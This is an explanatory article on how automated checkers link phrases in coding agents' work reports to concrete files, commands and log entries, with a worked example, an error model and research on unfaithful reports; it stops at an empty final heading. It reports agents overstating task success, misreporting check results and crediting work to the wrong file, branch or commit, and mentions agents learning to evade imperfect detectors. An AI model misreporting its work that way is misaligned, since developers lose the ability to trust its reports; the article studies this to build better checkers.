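# Resolving ambiguous references in agent reports to concrete files, commands and log entries

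## What does a checker have to resolve in an agent's report?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools to do things like open files, run commands and edit code, and it receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls and tool outputs is its trajectory. When the agent finishes, it usually writes a report, its own prose account of what it did and found. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these reports in real sessions between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They point out that a developer often reads nothing else before accepting the work, and that a later agent taking over the task may have no other history to go by.

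A claim is one checkable statement from a report, such as "the build passes". A checker is a program or model that compares claims with the trajectory and the environment (the files and services the agent worked on). For each claim, the checker returns a verdict of supported, contradicted or undecided.

Reinforcement learning gives a model's behaviour a numerical score, the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tests can score the code an agent produces but not whether its report on that code is true, so developers who want accurate reports need another source for that part of the reward, such as a checker's verdicts. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately, and they warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

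Some designers keep the agent's prose out of the reward. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a training environment in which a model writes programs and a verifier, a separate piece of software, tries to prove them correct. The environment records what the verifier returns and computes the score from that record alone, so the model gains nothing by claiming that its program verifies, and nobody has to work out what its phrases mean. But the model also has no incentive to describe its work accurately. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, covers the risk of computing the reward from a logged summary instead. The summary can diverge from what actually ran, and the agent is then rewarded for work it never did.

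A report checker falls between these designs. It reads the agent's prose and judges it against the trajectory, so it has to work out which file, command or log line each phrase refers to.

### One session and its three mentions

A user writes to a coding agent: "test_retry in the server tests fails, please fix it". The agent takes five steps.

| Event | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
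| e1 | runs tests/client/test_retry.py | fails with KeyError 'timeout' |
| e2 | runs tests/server/test_retry.py | fails with ConnectionRefusedError |
| e3 | adds "timeout: 30" to config/test.yaml | the file now has a timeout |
| e4 | reruns tests/client/test_retry.py | passes |
| e5 | reads config/prod.yaml | the file has no timeout |

A KeyError means a program looked up a setting by name and the setting was missing. A ConnectionRefusedError means nothing accepted the connection at the address the program tried. The two failures are probably unrelated. The agent then reports, "I added the timeout to the config. That test passes now, and the earlier error is gone."

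An artifact is a concrete thing that a claim can be about: a file, a code element such as a function, a command run, or a log entry. A mention is the words in the report that point to an artifact, and the mention's referent is the artifact that those words mean. Until the checker has chosen, every artifact that the mention could mean is a candidate. The choice itself, the decision that this mention means that artifact, is a link. The agent's report has three mentions that need one. ("The timeout" is a fourth, but it gives no trouble, since the agent added only one.)

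| Mention | Candidates | Reading by the request | Reading by the log | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the config" | config/test.yaml; config/prod.yaml | none | config/test.yaml, the only file the agent edited | yes |
| "That test" | tests/client/test_retry.py; tests/server/test_retry.py | the server test | the client test, the only one that passed | no |
| "the earlier error" | the KeyError in e1; the ConnectionRefusedError in e2 | the server test's error, so e2 | the error that stopped appearing, so e1 | no |

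"The config" is the easiest reference to resolve, because the agent is describing its own action and only one action in the trajectory fits, the edit in e3. A cruder rule, such as choosing the file the agent touched last, would pick config/prod.yaml because of e5, and the checker would then mark a true claim as false. The log is enough to identify which file the agent meant, but whether the agent should have edited that file is a separate question.

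"That test" is harder to resolve because the request and the log suggest different tests. The user asked about the server test, so anyone who reads only the request and the report will take "that test" to mean the server test, which failed in e2 and which the agent never reran. But only the client test ever passed, and the agent has just rerun it, so a reader of the log will take the phrase to describe e4. The checker shouldn't simply pick the candidate that makes the claim true, because its job is to find out whether the claim is true, and with this rule it could never catch an agent that fixed the wrong test and passed it off as the right one. If the checker always followed the request, it would wrongly fault an agent that meant e4 and said so clumsily. Nothing else in the trajectory shows which test the agent meant.

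The third mention depends mostly on the second. "The earlier error" is naturally the KeyError if "that test" is the client test, and the refused connection if it is the server test. The word "earlier" is slight evidence for e1, because e1 came first. But most people who write "the earlier error" only mean an error from before, and both errors came before the report.

The same bad verdict can come from the checker's mistake or the agent's. If the checker links "the config" to config/prod.yaml when the agent meant another file, the checker has made a wrong link, which is a link to an artifact other than the referent. If the agent writes that it added the timeout to config/prod.yaml when it actually edited another file, the agent has made a misattribution, which credits work to an artifact the work does not belong to. The sentence "That test passes now" could be a true remark about the client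 test or a misattribution to the server test.

### The kinds of mention

Agents refer to artifacts in at least eight ways, and each goes wrong for different reasons. The examples in the table fit the session above.

| Type | Example | Source of the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "It passes now" | the word fits either test and gives no description to choose by |
| Definite description | "the config" | several files fit, and each file can have several versions |
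| Demonstrative | "that test" | the request and the log bring different tests to the fore |
| Partial name or path | "test_retry.py" | two folders hold a file with this name |
| Ordering word | "the earlier error" | several runs failed, and the agent does not say earlier than what |
| Reference to an event | "the rerun" | one command may have several runs |
| Set | "all tests" | the agent gives no boundary: the repository, one folder, or the tests it ran |
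| Bridging | "the port" | no earlier words introduce it, and the trajectory may contain no referent |

Duplicate names are the most common problem, because programmers often put the tests for different parts of a system in parallel folders. The user in the session avoided it by adding "in the server tests", and the agent could have avoided it with two more words in its report.

A checker can also find the right artifact but check the wrong version of it, which is harder to notice. In one session that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that developers review before merging. The reference was easy to resolve because only one pull request could be meant. But developers had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix, and the merged version did not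 contain it. For a claim like this, the checker needs to identify both the artifact and the point in time. The same goes for config/test.yaml, which had no timeout until e3.

When a report mentions an event, a checker has to determine what type of thing it refers to, as well as how many. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, separates evidence units, such as documents, tool outputs and messages, from execution units, such as a tool call or a memory access. In everyday English, one noun can refer to either. "The test took forty seconds" is about a run, "the test covers retries" is about a file, and "the test complains about a missing key" is about an output. A checker that considers only file names will match all three sentences to a file, but only the second match will be correct.

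The survey also distinguishes between what happened, what influenced an outcome and what supports a claim. A link only shows the checker what happened. If the checker links "that test" to the client test and finds the run in e4, it still has to decide whether one passing run is enough to support "passes now".

When a report refers to a set of things, the checker has to decide what the set includes. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks the formatting and style of code, and filtered its output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line recorded 236 files checked in 144 milliseconds with no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean," but later validation found a formatting error. The agent had also run localization and build checks around the same time, and those had succeeded. If "all" refers to those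 checks, the report is true, but the filtered line can't establish that all 236 files were clean. A count makes a set somewhat easier to check. When another agent reported "7 locations updated", the checker had seven things to find, and one of them, a button on a chart, turned out to have received the supporting import and some metadata but no visible change.

Linguists call it bridging when someone mentions a thing that no one has introduced but that something else implies. For example, an agent may write "the port was closed" after a refused connection, even though no event in the session mentions a port. Readers understand that a connection needs a port, and a checker can perhaps recover its number from a configuration file that the agent never opened. But the port may also not exist anywhere, because the agent guessed at the cause. A checker cannot tell which case applies from the phrase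 alone.

### Coreference resolution, entity linking and decontextualization

Language processing researchers have worked for decades on similar tasks, mostly with encyclopedic, literary or news text, and three of those tasks are relevant here.

Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026) organise a recurring competition in this task. Their paper, *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, gives the example of a passage in which "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" all refer to one man. A system should find the three mentions and put them into one cluster. The competition's texts include news, fiction, Bible passages, Wikipedia articles and transcribed speech in 19 languages, so its results apply to agent reports only by analogy.

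The analogy works better for some types of mention than for others. Novák and colleagues restrict the competition to identity, where two expressions mean the very same thing. Some of their datasets also mark bridging and references to events or abstract matters, but those labels can differ slightly between datasets. A checker can therefore borrow more from this work for resolving "it" than for resolving "the rerun" or "the port". The organisers also concede that they cannot wholly separate identity from near-identity, where two things are almost but not quite the same. Near-identity is common in software, as with config/test.yaml before and after e3.

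As in coreference resolution, a mention in an agent's report can be far from what it refers to. The report comes at the end of a trajectory, so a great deal of tool output may separate the two. Widely used coreference collections consist mainly of documents with fewer than a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), because long texts take a lot of work to annotate. The 2026 competition deliberately added longer documents. In its new collection of French literary prose, the distance between the first and last mention of one entity reaches 11,583 words at the 95th percentile.

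A checker also has to resolve references that a report leaves out. In languages where speakers drop the subject pronoun, the competition's datasets insert an empty placeholder so that the missing subject can join a cluster. Agents drop subjects too. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to a different branch from the one that the requested pull request tracked. To check "Done", a checker must first find out what was supposed to be done, and only the user's request contains that information.

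Coreference resolution alone would not settle what "that test" means in the example session. If a system reads only the user's request and the agent's report, the phrase can only match the user's "test_retry in the server tests". If the system also reads the commands, the phrase could also mean the client test, which appears in e1 and e4. The answer therefore depends on which text the designer has the system read. Its output also just groups words, and a checker needs something to open or run.

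Entity linking connects a mention to one entry in a fixed inventory, or to none. The inventory has traditionally been an encyclopedia, where each person or town has its own page. For an agent's report, it would be the files and code elements in the repository together with the events in the trajectory. The checker would therefore have to build a new inventory for every session and account for changes as the agent creates, renames and deletes things. The option of "none" is important because a checker without it would have to link a mention such as "the port" to an entry even when none fits.

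Decontextualization rewrites a claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. For example, "That test passes now" might become "tests/client/test_retry.py passes after the agent added a timeout to config/test.yaml". The new sentence is far easier to check, but it also looks more certain than the original, because the rewriter chose the client test without saying that the reference was ambiguous. Someone who sees only the new sentence cannot know there was a choice. Coreference resolution groups expressions that refer to the same thing, entity linking picks the artifact, and decontextualization produces a sentence. One language model may well do all three in a single step, but a developer who wants to know why a verdict was wrong has to find out which of the three introduced the wrong link.

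### A description that fits nothing

Suppose the agent in the session had also written "The changelog is up to date", but the repository has no changelog. The checker could search everywhere and find no candidate, and it would then have to decide whether to call the claim contradicted or undecided. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about how to treat sentences like this.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, considered "the present King of France is bald", at a time when France was a republic. He held that a phrase such as "the present King of France" has no meaning by itself and that one must analyse the whole sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks his analysis of "The F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. In symbols:

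$$\exists x\,(Fx \wedge \forall y\,(Fy \rightarrow x=y) \wedge Gx)$$

If nothing is F, the first claim fails and the whole sentence is false. By this standard the checker returns "contradicted" for the changelog.

Denials are trickier because they can be read in two ways. On Russell's account, "the present King of France is not bald" is false if it means that there is a king of France and he is not bald (a "primary occurrence" of the description), but true if it means only that no bald king of France exists (a "secondary occurrence"). Agents write a lot of denials, such as "the changelog has no missing entries". A checker that follows Russell has to pick a reading, and if it picks the secondary one, it would credit an agent for nearly any denial about a thing that does not exist.

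Strawson replied in 1950, in *On Referring*. Cohen's university handout *Strawson* (2008), which quotes the article by page, sets out the argument. People refer by using expressions on particular occasions, and expressions do not refer by themselves. A speaker who says "the king of France is wise" tries to pick out someone and then attribute something to him. If there is no one to pick out, the speaker has attributed nothing, so the sentence as used on that occasion is neither true nor false. Strawson therefore treats the king's existence as a presupposition of the sentence, needed for it to be either true or false, whereas Russell treats it as something the sentence entails. A checker that follows Strawson returns "undecided" for the changelog.

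Russell and Strawson also disagree about descriptions that fit more than one thing, which are more common in a repository. Russell's second claim, that at most one thing is F, makes "the F is G" false whenever there are two Fs. The session has two config files, so on his account "I added the timeout to the config" would be false, although the agent added a timeout to one of them. Strawson objected that people say and believe "The table is covered with books" in a world with many tables. Moldovan gives the example of saying it on entering his own office. Vergauwen and Lam (2002), in *Incomplete Descriptions*, call this the problem of incomplete descriptions. A common defense of Russell treats the phrase as short for something longer, such as "the config that I edited". This is decontextualization, and it again raises the question of who supplies the missing words.

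Russell was unimpressed by the quarrel over the word "false". As tenSmeyer recounts, he called it "purely a verbal question": he preferred a usage in which every meaningful sentence is true or false, and his theory did not depend on it. For a checker whose verdicts feed a reward, the choice has consequences that one can calculate. *Anchor* (2026) scores agents that work in business-planning software by running named checks, each of which returns PASS, FAIL or NA. A check adds to the total only on PASS or FAIL and to the points earned only on PASS, so an NA counts neither way. For the constraint checks the score is

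$$c = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{earned}}{\text{total}}$$

and as long as c is below 100 the agent's whole reward is only 0.25c. Take ten constraint checks, of which nine pass and one returns NA. Then c is 100, and the parts of the reward for optimality and for tidy documentation open up, so that the total can reach 100. Score that one check as FAIL instead and c is 90, which leaves the agent with 22.5. These checks inspect the final state of a business system rather than prose, and an NA there has nothing to do with a failed reference. But the arithmetic would be the same for a checker of claims that borrowed the formula.

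Neither philosopher gives a checker a rule for every case, and there are reasons to let the wording decide. Cohen finds Strawson's account most convincing for words that depend on their context, such as "this", "that", "he" and "now". If someone points at an empty spot and says "She is on fire", it is natural to hold that they have made no statement. Descriptions without such words fit the account less well. Russell made the same complaint when he answered that Strawson's whole argument would have collapsed if he, Russell, had written "in 1905" instead of "present". In agent reports, this favours "undecided" when an agent writes "that test" and no test is in view. It favours "contradicted" when the agent writes out a full path and says that the test there passes, but no such file has ever existed, because the agent has left nothing for the context to fill in.

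A checker can sometimes reject a claim without finding the thing it refers to. According to *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, Strawson noticed that "the King of France is bald" seems impossible to evaluate, while "the King of France is behind that door" seems simply false. The paper more or less accepts the linguist Kai von Fintel's explanation that the second kind of sentence is wrong in two ways: there is no such king, and there is a further untruth that doesn't depend on him, which one can check by looking behind the door. Many claims in agents' reports are of this second kind because they are about what the agent did. If an agent writes "I ran the migration script" and the trajectory contains no command that ran any script, the checker can return "contradicted" without finding out whether a migration script exists. It can't do this for "the migration script is safe", because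 that claim contains nothing to check independently of the script.

A checker also has to resolve what the agent meant. Russell's theory of descriptions gives the conditions under which the words are true, and he wrote in his reply, *Mr Strawson on referring*, that he had never intended it as an account of the state of mind of people who use descriptions. To decide whether "that test" was a misattribution, a checker has to work out which test the agent meant, and its only evidence is the trajectory.

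Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims from coding sessions, and human annotators could not settle 56 of them, about one in seven, because the records did not establish the relevant state of the work. They left these claims unresolved rather than treating missing evidence as proof that they were false. A checker would return "undecided" both for these claims and for Strawson's gap, but a longer search of the logs cannot settle a Strawson case because there is no fact to find, whereas in Yang's cases there is a fact that the records do not establish.

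## How does a wrong link change the verdict on a claim?

A checker that makes a wrong link judges a different claim from the one in the report. Its verdict may be sound for that other claim, but it is partly luck whether it is also right for the agent's claim. In the session with two config files and two retry tests, a wrong link can lead the checker to reject a true claim or accept a false one.

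Suppose a checker links each mention of a file to the last file in the trajectory whose name fits, and each mention of a test to the latest run whose name fits. Both rules are reasonable defaults, because people mostly write about recent things.

The file rule links "the config" to config/prod.yaml because of e5, so the checker marks a true claim as contradicted. If the agent had stopped at e4, the same rule would have linked the phrase to config/test.yaml and the checker would have returned "supported". The agent loses the point because it looked at one more file before writing its report, which its developers probably want it to do.

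Suppose that by "That test passes now" the agent meant the server test, as the user's request suggests, and that the server still refuses connections. The claim is false, but the latest run that fits is the client test in e4, which passed, so the checker returns "supported". Because it chose the client test, the checker will also take "the earlier error" in the next claim to mean the KeyError, find no KeyError in e4 and support that claim too, so the user gets a verified report even though the server test still fails.

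The same thing can happen when the checker finds the right artifact in the wrong version. In one session that Yang and colleagues analysed, an agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The log contained a healthy result, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code), and later checks found that the new build had not yet started. A checker that linked the claim to that result without comparing commits would have marked the claim as supported.

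### Right verdicts from wrong links

A wrong link changes the verdict only if the wrong artifact and the referent disagree about the claim. That leaves six cases.

| Claim | Link | Does the linked artifact support the claim? | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | right | yes | supported | correct |
| true | wrong | no | contradicted | true claim rejected |
| true | wrong | yes | supported | correct, on the wrong evidence |
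| false | right | no | contradicted | correct |
| false | wrong | yes | supported | false claim credited |
| false | wrong | no | contradicted | correct, on the wrong evidence |

Suppose the agent writes "the earlier error is gone", meaning the KeyError, and the claim is true. A checker that links the phrase to the refused connection might search the output of e4 for a ConnectionRefusedError, find none and return "supported". The verdict is correct, but the missing ConnectionRefusedError is not evidence for it, because the client test had never produced that error.

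A wrong link that still gives the right verdict does no harm in that instance if the verdict only feeds a score, but it can mislead someone who acts on the evidence. Suppose the agent falsely reports that the server test passes, and the checker links the claim to e1, the first run with a matching name. The checker finds a KeyError there and correctly returns "contradicted", but its explanation doesn't mention the refused connection. A developer who reads the explanation will open config/test.yaml, see that the timeout is already there, and may well decide that the checker is out of date and the agent was right. An agent that receives the explanation as feedback may rerun the client test, see it pass, and repeat its false claim with more confidence.

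A checker can reach the right verdict on a claim even when it has linked the claim to the wrong artifact. A developer who measures only how often the verdicts are right will count these cases as successes and overestimate how well the checker finds artifacts.

### A simple model

A small calculation gives a sense of the scale. Let *a* be the share of mentions that the checker links correctly, and let *s* be the chance that a wrongly chosen artifact supports the claim. Assume that each claim has one mention to resolve, that errors on different claims are independent, and that once the checker has an artifact it always judges correctly whether that artifact supports the claim. Assume too that it never returns "undecided". Then

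$$P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{true}) = (1-a)(1-s)$$

$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{false}) = (1-a)\,s$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the checker rejects 7% of true claims and supports 3% of false ones. Seven per cent sounds tolerable, but a report contains many claims. If a report makes ten true claims, the chance that the checker rejects at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$$

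About half of completely honest ten-claim reports would receive at least one "contradicted" verdict. To bring that share below 10% with the same *s*, the checker would have to link about 98.5% of mentions correctly.

The two error rates always add up to 1 − *a*. Better linking lowers both, while a change in *s* only trades one type of error for the other. How much each type matters depends on how many claims are false. Yang and colleagues judged 2,356 claims from randomly sampled work reports, and the precision and recall they report for their detector imply that roughly a fifth of those claims were false or unsupported. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true and 20 are false. At the values above, the checker would wrongly reject 5.6 of the true claims, correctly contradict 19.4 of the false ones and credit the other 0.6. More than one in five of its "contradicted" verdicts would therefore fall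 on a true claim.

If *s* increases to 0.8 and everything else stays the same, wrong rejections drop to 1.6 and credited false claims rise to 1.6. The share of correct verdicts goes up from about 94% to about 97% because more of the wrong links happen to produce the correct verdict. Someone tracking that share would think the checker had improved, although it makes as many wrong links as before and credits nearly three times as many false claims.

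It is doubtful that wrong links occur independently, as "that test" and "the earlier error" show. If they come in clusters, the average number of wrong rejections stays the same but fewer reports contain them, which would make 52% too high. Assuming perfect judgement has the opposite effect and makes the figure too low. If the checker also misjudged one artifact in ten, it would reject about 16% of true claims, and about 82% of honest ten-claim reports would have at least one claim rejected.

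### What makes *s* high in a repository

A wrong link is more likely to support a claim by accident in a repository than in an encyclopedia, because repositories are more repetitive. A randomly chosen person is unlikely to have been born in Vancouver in 1936, but an agent that keeps working until its tests pass leaves a log with many passing runs. If 16 of the 20 test runs in a log passed, a checker that picks a wrong run at random will find support for "the test passes" about 80% of the time. The problem is worse for claims of absence, such as "no errors" or "the warning is gone", because they fit nearly any output the checker could pick by mistake.

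Files can also be duplicated. *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) found that 3.9% of files had an exact copy within their own project, and that 99.7% of exact copies shared their name. People often copy a whole directory or module at once, so the surrounding folder may look the same too. The study counted only exact copies, so near-copies, which differ by a few lines, would add to the 3.9%.

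For many claims, a link to the wrong one of two identical files still gives the right verdict, because whatever is true of one file's contents is true of the other's. It helps to give the model separate values for the chance that a wrong artifact supports a true claim, *s*<sub>T</sub>, and the chance that it supports a false one, *s*<sub>F</sub>. The model then rejects true claims at a rate of (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*<sub>T</sub>) and accepts false ones at a rate of (1 − *a*)*s*<sub>F</sub>. For claims about contents, exact copies push *s*<sub>T</sub> towards 1 and *s*<sub>F</sub> towards 0, which lowers both error rates.

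An agent may mean to fix the server's copy of a file, edit the client's copy by mistake and report the server's copy as fixed. That claim is false, but the client's copy, which has the same name and is one folder away, would seem to support it. Yang and colleagues found errors of this general kind, in which work or information is credited to the wrong place, in 28 (about 8%) of the 339 false or unsupported claims that they classified in agents' reports. For such claims *s*<sub>F</sub> may be close to 1, because the artifact that confused the agent is also the one most likely to confuse the checker.

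Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked a small set of real claims made by an agent. They run a coordinating agent on a live platform for AI agents, and it announces fixes to the platform's shared code. For all ten announcements that claimed a specific change to a specific file, they used fixed rules to search for the change. For six of the ten, the expected code was in the file the agent named.

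In one of the four failures, Lei and Lei searched two directories and did not find the expected setting, but a file called database.py in a third directory did contain it. The agent may well have been right, and the checker rejected its claim because the right file was not among the candidates. In two other cases, the agent named one file and the expected code was in another. In the fourth, the expected code was within the searched directories, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce the rule that had caused the failure.

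They also tried a looser test, which accepted the expected code anywhere in the directories they searched. Eight claims passed instead of six. In both of the additional passes, the agent had named the wrong file. The database.py claim, which was probably right, failed again because its directory was still outside the search. In the model's terms, the looser test raised *s* without raising *a*. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they cover only ten claims from a single system, checked by the people who run it.

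### Evidence from fact-checking

Research on automated fact-checking has more data, but the data covers Wikipedia articles and medical tweets rather than agents' reports, so the findings apply only by analogy. These systems retrieve passages that seem relevant to a claim, and a model uses them to judge the claim. Retrieving a passage about the wrong person causes the same problem as linking "that test" to the wrong run.

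*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate errors in finding evidence from errors in judging it. The study ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, on the same claims under two conditions. In one, the model could search only a small store of passages selected by human annotators. In the other, it could search the full collection, which for the Wikipedia claims meant 5.4 million pages. Of the 293 claims, 193 came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two sets of claims written to be checked against Wikipedia. Of those 193, 65 were labelled "not enough information", so the right answer for them is the equivalent of "undecided".

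With the small stores, the system got 16 of the 65 claims wrong. Fifteen of those errors were among the 26 claims where the store happened to hold evidence for a related claim, and in almost all of them the system returned a definite verdict. For the other 39 claims, the store held nothing on the subject, and the system made one error and nearly always abstained.

The full Wikipedia collection has pages on the subject of all these claims, and with it the system abstained far less often. It correctly abstained on 6 of 34 such claims in FEVER, down from 24, and on 8 of 31 in FEVER 2.0, down from 25. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of supported or refuted, and the other three were technical failures. Performance on claims that did have evidence barely changed, with 56 of 66 correct in FEVER, down from 57, and 45 of 62 in FEVER 2.0, up from 44.

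Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified the 48 verdicts, so some of the verdicts may be right and the labels wrong. They had also used these claims while developing the system, but in a separate run on 714 new Wikipedia claims, overall accuracy was within a few points of the original result. Single-pass search correctly answered only 67 of the 238 claims with this label.

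The simple model leaves out the error of linking a claim to the wrong event when the trajectory contains no evidence about it. For example, an agent's report may mention a test that the agent never ran. The right verdict is then "undecided" or, depending on the wording, "contradicted". But a trajectory of several hundred events will nearly always contain something similar, and the results on Wikipedia suggest that a model will tend to use it.

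The same study shows why perfect judgement can't be assumed, even when the model has the right evidence. With the small stores, the system made 62 errors across all three datasets on claims that had evidence, and in 56 of them the model had the complete annotated evidence. One claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right passage and reasoned that it refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation step detected the inconsistency and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". A developer who sees only that final answer could easily blame the search, even though it had succeeded. In a report checker, a developer could blame a correct link in the same way.

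Automated fact-checkers can confuse subjects with similar names. The system in *DeFactoNLP* (Reddy, Rocha and Esteves, 2018) looked up a claim's subject by finding the Wikipedia page with the most similar title. The paper reports that the system sometimes labelled claims wrongly because it had used an unrelated page with a similar name. For a claim about the film *Soul Food*, for example, it retrieved sentences about the soundtrack. The paper does not count such cases. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on checking multi-step reasoning, gives a recent example in which a model verifying its own answer to a question about Lake Eden relied on a passage about a hamlet called Eden.

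Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, measured how much credit such confusions can earn. They looked at FActScore, a measure that breaks a text into single facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. For a set of facts *F* and a source *C* such as Wikipedia,

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{1}[f \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A scoring method that accepts support for each fact from any page can give a perfect score to a biography that mixes up two people. A Llama model was asked for a biography of Dick Hanley and combined the birth year of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure, both named Dick Hanley. The biography scored 100% because every fact had support on some page, even though the man it described never existed.

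Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same individual. It then links each group *F*<sub>i</sub> to the single best-matching page, *C*<sub>i</sub>\*, and checks the whole group against that page:

$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i}\sum_{f \in F_i} \mathbb{1}[f \text{ is supported by } C_i^{*}]$$

They collected 500 names that several people share, with 4.6 people per name on average. Human annotators scored 300 of the biographies that language models wrote for these names, 100 from each of three models.

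| Model | Each fact checked against any page | Facts about one individual checked against one page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The looser measure overrated all three models and ranked Llama above Tulu, while the stricter one ranked Tulu above Llama. The models are long out of date, but the flaw is in the scoring method, and a checker that accepts support for each sentence of a report from anywhere in the trajectory would have the same flaw. It could accept a report that test_retry.py covers the new timeout, runs in two seconds and passes, even if each part were true of a different file.

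Checking related sentences against one artifact would catch that report but not the one in the example session. D-FActScore links a group to the page that best matches its facts, and "that test passes now, and the earlier error is gone" matches the client test best whether or not the agent meant that test. If a group contains a single fact, the best match is whichever page supports it, so grouping gives no protection.

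A poor linker can also make fact-checking worse. Wührl, Grimminger and Klinger (2023), in *An Entity-based Claim Extraction Pipeline for Real-world Biomedical Fact-checking*, studied claims from medical tweets, which are worded more casually than the scientific evidence. They used an off-the-shelf tool to link each medical term to an entry in a large medical vocabulary, then replaced the term with the entry's official name, so "medicines causes blood clots" became "pharmaceutical preparations causes thrombus". Performance fell for all five fact-checking models they tried, although they had expected the official names to match the evidence better. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 29.7 to 22.6.

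Average precision stayed at about 80% while recall fell from 20.5 to 14.4, which suggests that with the replaced names the models mostly missed correct verdicts and did not give many more wrong ones. Wührl and colleagues suspected that the linker might be too unreliable for the language of tweets, and argued that a fair test of the idea would need correct links. Their experiment can't show whether the verdicts got worse because the links were wrong or because the idea doesn't work. A developer who adds a linking step to a report checker and sees the verdicts get worse won't be able to tell either, unless somebody has labelled the right artifact for each mention.

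## How often do agents credit work to the wrong artifact, and can a checker tell?

When a claim and an artifact don't match, the checker may have linked the claim to the wrong artifact, or the agent may have credited its work to the wrong one. Which is more likely depends partly on how often agents miscredit their work. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, whose coding sessions supplied several earlier examples.

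### Disputed claims from real sessions

The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection. Developers contribute by installing a logging tool called Entire and opting in to publishing their agents' transcripts alongside their code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had already used a language model to search such sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent did. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of Tang and Chen's annotations, all labeled as inaccurate self-reporting.

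The researchers found each quotation in its transcript and kept it only if a user had challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims from 297 cases. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently, comparing each one with the records of the work. They assigned 339 claims to a category, but the records were not enough to categorize the other 56.

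| Category | Claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | claimed completeness (110), claimed behaviour under some condition (71), an intermediate result taken as proof (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | check outcomes (21), action history (13), quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | unsupported causes (25), incorrect rules (17) |
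| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | wrong object (13), wrong state (12), wrong source (3) |

A claim can belong to more than one category, so the rows add up to more than 339. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.757 across the eleven subtypes and ranged from 0.655 to 0.934. Kappa is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The average is respectable, but a single disagreement can change kappa a lot for a subtype with three claims.

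Misattribution is the smallest category. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 6% to 12%, and the way the claims were selected could bias the figure in either direction. Users soon notice when a button they asked for is missing, but a fix on the wrong branch can go unnoticed for a long time, and unnoticed errors never enter the sample. On the other hand, a mismatch between two commit numbers is easy to prove, so agents may admit this error more readily than a bad explanation. Yang and colleagues also excluded claims that the records could not settle, which favours well-documented problems.

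The population is also narrow, consisting of early adopters who work in public repositories. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced 94.9% of the annotated responses in their copy of SWE-chat, which covers January to April 2026. The frequencies may differ for other agents or newer models.

### Real work in the wrong place

In the first case, a user supplied the HTML of a web page card that gave the reason for an error only in a tooltip, and asked the agent to print the reason on the card itself. The agent said that the HTML came from the onboarding model selector, a component called ModelSelectCard, but the card's header and badges matched a separate card renderer in providers.js. The agent then edited a different part of the interface, a list on the Settings page, and reported that the reason would "show inline below the model ID" in the card that the user had asked about.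 It changed that card only later.

In the second case, an agent reported that a fix to a release workflow was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged before the fix was pushed. The fix did reach the branch, and because the merged pull request and the push shared a branch name, the error is easy to make and to miss. A checker would miss it by looking for the fix on the branch, but would catch it by looking in the merged pull request.

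In the third case, an agent pushed a fix and called production "deployed and healthy", but the old process was still running. The agent had relied on the result of promoting an older commit (promotion is the step that makes a build live).

The count of 28 probably understates how often work ends up somewhere other than where the agent claims. One agent pushed to the wrong repository and reported "Done", which Yang and colleagues classed as overstated completeness because the requested delivery had not happened. They classed another agent the same way after it updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", although the page used separate controls that still had the old text inputs. This makes sense for a taxonomy of reporting errors, but a checker faces much the same problem in all of these cases, since it finds real work close to where the work should be.

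### How common is it in ordinary reports?

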